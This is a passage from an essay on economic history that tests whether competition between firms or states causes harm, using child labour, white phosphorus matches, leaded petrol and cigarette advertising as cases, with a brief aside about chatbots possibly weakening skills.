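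Enforcement mattered as much as the limits. After 1847 some owners sent women and teenagers in and out of the mill in relays, so that inspectors could not tell how long each person had worked. Parliament responded in 1850 with a compromise. Workers accepted ten and a half hours on weekdays, and in return everyone covered by the law had to start and finish within the same fixed period. France had passed a child labour law in 1841 but left businessmen to supervise it voluntarily. Marx reports that the law never took effect in practice, and that the first paid inspector, appointed in 1853, covered a single region.

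### The Staffordshire potters' petition

The early Factory Acts did not apply to potteries. In 1841 an official report described the exploitation of children there, but the BBC's *Children in Staffordshire's potteries* says the report had little practical effect in the short term.

In July 1863 the reformer Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords that a new commission had found about 11,000 people aged 6 to 18 working in the Staffordshire potteries, according to Hansard. They usually worked from 6:30 am to 6:30 pm, and sometimes until 8 or 9 pm. Some worked in drying rooms where a doctor had measured temperatures of up to 148°F (64°C). When an inspector tested 243 children from different factories, 48% did not know their letters.

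Earlier that year, 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, had asked for a law that would bind them too. They deplored the harms to children but wrote, in a passage Marx quotes, that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" among manufacturers. They were asserting P3 and part of P4 about their own industry.

The number of firms helps explain why the 26 petitioners expected an agreement to fail. North Staffordshire had 180 earthenware and china factories, according to *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*. If all the petitioners had cut children's hours, more than 150 competitors could have carried on as before.

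The petition is good evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, but it has two weaknesses. Most factories did not sign it, and some of their owners may have been content with things as they were. The signatories also included large firms, which could probably bear the cost of complying with a law more easily than small workshops.

In another case, the small firms wanted a law. Marx describes how cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871, because raw cotton had become expensive. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support them. The original agreement was not made for the workers' welfare, but it illustrates how voluntary restraint can help whichever competitor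 is best placed to exploit it.

The potters did not immediately persuade the government. On 16 July 1863 a minister said that it did not intend to bring potteries under the Factory Act (Hansard). In 1864 Parliament brought them under it anyway, along with match-making and several other trades. The commission's report and Shaftesbury's campaign probably mattered at least as much as the petition. The principle of protecting women and children was also no longer new. The speaker presenting the bill declined to argue for it again, because Parliament had discussed it fully when it passed the first Factory Acts (Hansard).

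A common rule achieved much less in chimney sweeping. Parliament had banned the use of climbing boys, but Shaftesbury estimated that about 2,000 were still at work, some as young as five. Many owners of houses and mills insisted on a boy instead of a sweeping machine, and rural magistrates would not impose the penalties. London, with three million people, had only one or two climbing boys left. A master sweep from Nottingham testified against the practice, but he could not end it while customers demanded boys and other sweeps supplied them.

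### Was child labour declining anyway?

The main objection to crediting these laws is that child labour would have declined without them. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, argued that new machinery was reducing mills' demand for children, while rising incomes were making parents less willing to send them. If so, the industry could move away from child labour without a law, despite competition between mills.

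Other research supports part of this. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of jobs in English cotton mills fell significantly before effective legislation arrived in the early 1830s. The first mills had hired mostly children because adults without factory experience were not very productive there. As the industry grew, so did the supply of experienced adults, and it was in owners' own interest to hire them instead of children, even without moral or legal pressure.

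The dates are open to dispute, however. In a 2015 paper quoted by DBx (2024) in *Quotation of the Day*, Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge write that child labour peaked in the 1830s, before the first enforceable law in 1847. Galbi treats the legislation of the early 1830s as effective. If the 1833 act did work, we would also expect a peak in the 1830s.

The factory inspectors' returns suggest that the 1833 Factory Act reduced child labour. Children under 13 made up about 13% of cotton workers in 1835 and about 5% in 1838. Machines and incomes rarely change enough in three years to explain such a fall. Some of the recorded fall was probably false, because Britain had no general registration of births until 1837 and parents could lie about a child's age.

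Later returns fit poorly with a simple version of Nardinelli's argument. Children's share rose again after 1850 and reached about 14% in 1874, even though incomes had grown. By then the children were working half days under the 1844 rules and attending school. The law therefore changed the terms of child labour more than it reduced the number of child workers.

Jane Humphries (2000) raises a different objection in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*. Nardinelli had used a model in which individuals choose what is best for them to describe child labour as a sensible response to industrialisation. Humphries questions how realistic that model is for the decisions that sent young children into such workplaces. A six-year-old did not weigh wages against schooling, and a parent who did might not have considered all the harm to the child. P2 of the race argument could therefore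 hold inside a family. The debate continues, as You and Tertzakian (2025) note in *Child labour and industrialization*, which uses children's age certificates and school records from cotton factories.

Both sides can be partly right, because a law can bring forward a change that was already coming. Suppose children's share of an industry with 200,000 workers would have fallen steadily from 13% to 5% over 15 years without a law, and fell in three years with one. The law would then have prevented 96,000 years of child labour, even though the share ended up the same. (The 15 years and the size of the industry are invented.)

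A monopolist would probably also have employed children wherever they were cheaper, because the harm fell on the children rather than on profits. Tuttle also cites the historian Ivy Pinchbeck, who argued in 1930 that hours and conditions had been just as bad in the older domestic industries. Competition better explains why the potters found it hard to stop employing children than why the practice began.

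### American states and child-made goods

In the United States, states competed with each other, as firms did. By 1916 public opinion had turned against child labour, but state laws varied widely. That year Congress passed an act to bar goods from crossing state lines if the factory that made them had recently employed children under 14, or children aged 14 and 15 for more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week or at night.

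Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, challenged the act. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) summarises the government's defence, which clearly applies the race argument to states. When a state considered limiting child labour, manufacturers objected that they could not compete with those in a neighbouring state that had no such limit. The government said that states had repealed good laws, and defeated or postponed others, solely because of this objection.

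A state could not easily protect its manufacturers from competition with child-made goods. It might have been able to keep those goods out of its own shops, but its manufacturers would still have competed with them in every other state and in foreign markets.

The government also thought there was "much reason" to believe that child labour was not cheaper. This weakens P3, but the pressure remained because legislators acted on what manufacturers told them. If the manufacturers were wrong, states that gave way sacrificed children's welfare for nothing. A trial ban in one state might then have done as much good as a national rule, by showing that mills could survive without child labour.

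The court struck down the act by five votes to four. The majority accepted that some states' laws might put their businesses at a disadvantage, but held that Congress had no power to even out such differences. It also noted that every state already limited child labour in some way. North Carolina, for example, set a minimum age of 12. Competition had therefore kept standards lower than Congress wanted, but had not eliminated them.

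Congress tried again in 1919 by taxing companies that used child labour, but the Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. The first lasting federal law was the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which the court upheld in 1941.

Much of the decline in American child labour came before the 1938 act. Census figures show that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds in work fell from about 18% in 1910 to about 5% in 1930. State laws may not explain much of the decline either. In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, Carolyn Moehling (1999) compared children just above and just below states' minimum ages around the turn of the century and found that the limits had little effect. Nardinelli's objection is therefore probably stronger for the United States than for Britain, at least for the 1938 act.

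### Matches and phossy jaw

Matches made with white phosphorus were cheap and would strike on any surface, but the fumes could give workers a disease they called phossy jaw. It caused severe pain and abscesses, and many patients lost part or all of the jaw. Fischer gives a death rate of up to 40%. Shaftesbury told the Lords that a surgeon in Vienna had recognised the danger of the fumes in about 1845.

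The best evidence for the United States comes from a report by the reformer John Andrews, published by the Bureau of Labor (1910). Andrews and government agents investigated 15 of the country's 16 match factories. These employed 3,591 people, 65% of whom worked where they were exposed to white phosphorus. The share was 95% among women and 83% among children under 16. Andrews quickly found records of more than 100 cases of poisoning, although some manufacturers had claimed that serious cases had ended 20 years earlier.

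A harmless substitute, phosphorus sesquisulphide, was available and added less than 5% to the cost. Andrews wrote that many manufacturers would gladly have used it, but that competition was too intense for any one of them to switch alone.

Suppose a batch of matches costs $100 to make and sells for $103, and using a substitute for white phosphorus adds $5 to the cost. A manufacturer that switches alone goes from a $3 profit to a $2 loss on each batch. If all of them switch and the price rises to $108, each still earns $3, and customers pay about 5% more. The manufacturers lose almost nothing from a common rule, so they have little reason to resist one. The three that Andrews mentions were all willing to accept a ban. One of them owned the American patent on the substitute and offered to let its rivals use it on equal terms if white phosphorus became illegal.

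The forces in P4 had each failed. Wages could not reflect the danger, because some employers did not tell workers about it and those who fell ill often left without telling their colleagues why. Reputation failed because few buyers knew of the disease. One American company offered thousands of boxes of safe matches for sale, but gave up when the public showed no interest in paying slightly more. In Britain the Salvation Army opened a factory in 1891 that used non-toxic red phosphorus, yet Fischer notes that white phosphorus remained in use until 1910. Some companies also hid the problem. A court fined the London match company Bryant and May in 1898 for failing to report 17 cases of poisoning, according to the University of Manchester's *Match girls were trailblazers for workers rights argues researcher*.

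Many European governments first tried safety rules that required ventilation, dental inspections, mouthwash and separate washrooms. These precautions reduced the disease without ending it, and their cost helped drive small manufacturers out of business. Finland gave up on regulation and banned white phosphorus in 1872, and Denmark followed in 1874. Andrews reported that neither country had a case over the next 35 years.

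Countries that exported matches had a further reason to hesitate. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban once other countries adopted one. Sweden banned the sale of the poisonous matches at home but let its factories make them for export. The Berne Convention of 1906 dealt with this by prohibiting manufacture, import and sale together. Seven countries signed it at first, and Britain joined after passing its own ban in 1908.

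The United States did not sign. Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, found that nearly every interested party supported abolition but that, as with child labour, no state wanted to act first. In 1912 Congress imposed a tax of two cents per hundred matches, which would have added ten cents to the cost of a box of 500. The Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* calls the tax prohibitive, and production soon stopped. The Diamond Match Company had by then given up its exclusive rights to the patent on safe matches, so the law did not give it a monopoly.

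The law covered only matches, and Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, investigated later cases of the disease among people who made fireworks or prepared phosphorus. Only three of the country's 57 fireworks manufacturers used white phosphorus, so competition had not forced the rest to adopt it. Children also died after mistaking the white phosphorus fireworks for sweets. Louisiana banned the sale of these fireworks in 1924, and one large distributor stopped handling them voluntarily.

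### What the French match monopoly did

France is a rare real case for the monopoly test. According to Smith, the French state had held a monopoly on matches since 1872 and ran it directly from 1890. If competition between firms was the only reason match makers kept using white phosphorus, the monopoly should have stopped using it as soon as it had a practical substitute.

Andrews believed that the state, as monopolist, banned white phosphorus in 1897 as a matter of business policy. It had to pay for cases of poisoning, so it found a substitute. On this account, the state acted because it bore the loss itself, as we would expect from the race argument.

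Historical research on the French match workers is less favourable to the monopoly. The publisher's summary of *Phossy jaw and the French match workers* (1989) calls the change, which it dates to 1898, a victory for organised labour. According to Gordon, an official committee was still finding fault with the alternatives in 1895. One kind of match tended to ignite with a little pop, and another was hard to light. The state's matches were already of poor quality and faced fierce competition from contraband, so parliament and the finance ministry considered a campaign against smuggling to make a ban on white phosphorus affordable.

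A monopoly thus did the same harm for several years, though it still faced competition from illegal matches. The two accounts of why it stopped are compatible. Strikes and compensation claims make poisoning more expensive for an employer, and an employer with no legal rivals can more easily afford to respond. Competition probably delayed the end of white phosphorus use in many countries, but removing legal competitors was not enough to end it.

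### Lead in petrol

Leaded petrol harmed people's cognitive capacities. In 1921 General Motors engineers discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful designs. Cars released the lead in their exhaust, and children breathed it in or swallowed it with dust.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, or about 2.6 per person. The estimated average loss for people born between 1966 and 1970 was 5.9 points. They used blood tests from national surveys where these existed, worked out likely lead levels for people born earlier from records of leaded petrol use, and then applied published estimates of how lead affects IQ.

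These figures are estimates, not measurements of individuals. Some of the lead in children's blood came from paint and water pipes, so petrol did not cause all of the loss. The link between lead and IQ also comes from observational studies, though many of these studies agree. The loss would still be very large if it were half the estimate.

Rivalry explains little of this. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive, and it was the only American seller until 1948, though it later had three competitors. In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission complained that the four companies were competing too little on price, but a court rejected its case. Oil refiners did compete to offer petrol that prevented knocking, but Amoco sold an unleaded premium brand in the eastern states for decades. At least one large refiner could therefore hold back, contrary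 to a strict version of P3.

P2, by contrast, holds almost completely. Drivers who bought leaded petrol got smoother engines, while the lead spread to everyone who lived near the road. Monopolists had no reason to consider that harm, and they didn't. Algeria's state-owned oil industry was the last in the world to supply leaded petrol for cars, and stopped in 2021. Innospec, by then the main remaining producer of the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive.

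The harm from leaded petrol lasted longer partly because the industry had control over the science. After several workers died from making the lead additive in 1924, some scientists warned that leaded exhaust could slowly poison the public. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research. For the next four decades, much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and that it was harmless below a certain level.

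Independent researchers gradually overturned this view. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (Needleman and colleagues, 1979) compared children with high and low levels of lead in their milk teeth. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an IQ test.

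But a change in car design came first. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the converters. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol to be widely available. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and tightened the limit sharply in 1985. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, more than 70 years after it went on sale.

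A common rule was still necessary, because petrol buyers had no reason to protect other people's children from lead. But it was meant to stop companies from harming other people, not to free them from a race they disliked. If chatbots slowly weaken people's skills, independent research may matter more than relief from competition, since the companies that hold most of the data would also have a reason to doubt the harm.

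### The cigarette advertising ban

Cigarette advertising was closer to a rat race. Companies used much of it to persuade smokers to switch brands, so one company's campaign partly cancelled out another's.

The cigarette companies could not easily agree to spend less on advertising. Such an agreement might have broken competition law, and any company that kept advertising while the others cut back would have gained customers. Television had also become less attractive to them after the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 1967 that broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements must also give airtime to warnings about smoking. Broadcasters ended up showing roughly one warning for every three advertisements.

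In 1969 the cigarette industry told Congress it was willing to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked for protection from competition law so that the companies could stop together. Broadcasters, who stood to lose more than $200 million a year, objected. Congress passed a ban, which took effect in January 1971.

Cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin (1988) found in *Finessing the Political System* that the ban on broadcast advertising raised the value of tobacco companies' shares, which suggests that investors expected the companies to benefit. But the companies soon turned to magazines, billboards and sponsorship, and by 1975 they were spending $491 million, about as much as in 1970 after inflation. A rule that covers one form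 of competition may therefore save competitors money only for a while.

Cigarette sales rose after the ban, from 3,985 per adult in 1970 to about 4,150 in 1973. They had fallen from about 4,280 in 1967 while the warnings were on air. Most of the warnings disappeared along with the advertisements, because broadcasters no longer had advertisements to balance. *The Demand for Cigarettes* (Hamilton, 1972) estimated that the warnings had reduced smoking by several times as much as advertising had increased it. If that is right, the ban removed the stronger of the two influences.

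These figures do not prove that the ban increased smoking. Prices and incomes were also changing, and the ban may have discouraged some teenagers from starting, which would take years to show in total sales. The evidence does show that a rule can end a wasteful contest and benefit the competitors while doing little for the people they harm.

A monopolist would probably have spent less on television advertising because it had no rival brands, but it would still have sold cigarettes. France's state tobacco monopoly, which Smith traces to a decree of 1810, sold them for generations. The main harm therefore resembles the earlier game of joint exploitation, with a rat race over advertising in addition. Congress dealt with the rat race first, at the companies' request.

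### The cases side by side

The race argument fits leaded petrol worst and white phosphorus best, since match manufacturers had a cheap alternative to white phosphorus and several were willing to accept a ban.

| | Child labour | White phosphorus | Leaded petrol | Cigarette advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who competed? | Mills, potteries and American states | Match companies and exporting countries | One seller of the additive until 1948, then a few | A few large companies |
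| Who bore the harm? | Children | Match workers | Mainly children | Smokers |
| Would a monopolist have done the same? | Probably | Yes, for a time, as in France | Yes | It would have advertised less but still sold cigarettes |
| What ended it? | Laws, better machines and rising incomes, in disputed proportions | National bans, a treaty and an American tax | Catalytic converters, new evidence and regulation | A law ended broadcast advertising, but smoking continued |
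| How long did it take? | 31 years from the 1833 act to cover British potteries; 22 years from the first American federal act to a lasting one | About 67 years from the discovery in Vienna to the American tax | 73 years from the first sale to the American ban | 7 years from the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because each begins with a different event. The delay for leaded petrol, for instance, begins when the product went on sale, while the delay for cigarettes begins with an official report that came more than a decade after strong evidence of harm.

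### Why famous cases mislead

All four examples ended in well-known laws, which is partly why people remember them. Anyone who looks for lessons only in such cases will overestimate both how often competition causes serious harm and how often a law corrects it.

Suppose people have feared a harmful race in 100 industries (the numbers are invented). In 60, the harm was trivial or never came. In 20, it came and then faded as technology or incomes changed. In 12, it continued without an effective rule, and in the last 8 a law ended it. The fear was therefore justified in 40 of the 100 cases, and a law ended the harm in 8 of those 40. A historian who studied only those 8 would find that the fear was always justified and that the law always worked.

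Fears that did not come true are easy to overlook, such as the prediction that factory laws would let foreign rivals ruin the cotton industry, or the worry about calculators in classrooms. Failed rules also attract less attention than successful ones. Climbing boys remained at work for decades after Parliament first banned the practice, and many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Even in the famous cases, people can easily credit a law with a decline that had already begun.

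The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction, because it contains few examples of harms that nobody noticed. Doctors could see a diseased jaw, and Vienna's hospitals linked the disease to match factories within about a dozen years of the industry's start. Losing a few IQ points to lead has no visible effect in a particular child, and researchers needed half a century to demonstrate the loss. Gradual damage to skill or judgement would be just as hard to spot, so the small number of well-known cases is weak evidence that such harms are rare.

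A fairer test would start with predictions and check how all of them turned out. The commission that reported on the potteries went on to investigate many other trades. Parliament brought the potteries and a few others under the Factory Acts in 1864, but left most of the rest until 1867. A historian could compare children's hours and schooling in the two groups over those three years, to separate the effect of the law from that of rising wages and better machines. Recent rules, such as Australia's age limit for social media, allow a similar test if researchers choose their comparisons before anyone knows whether the rules have worked.
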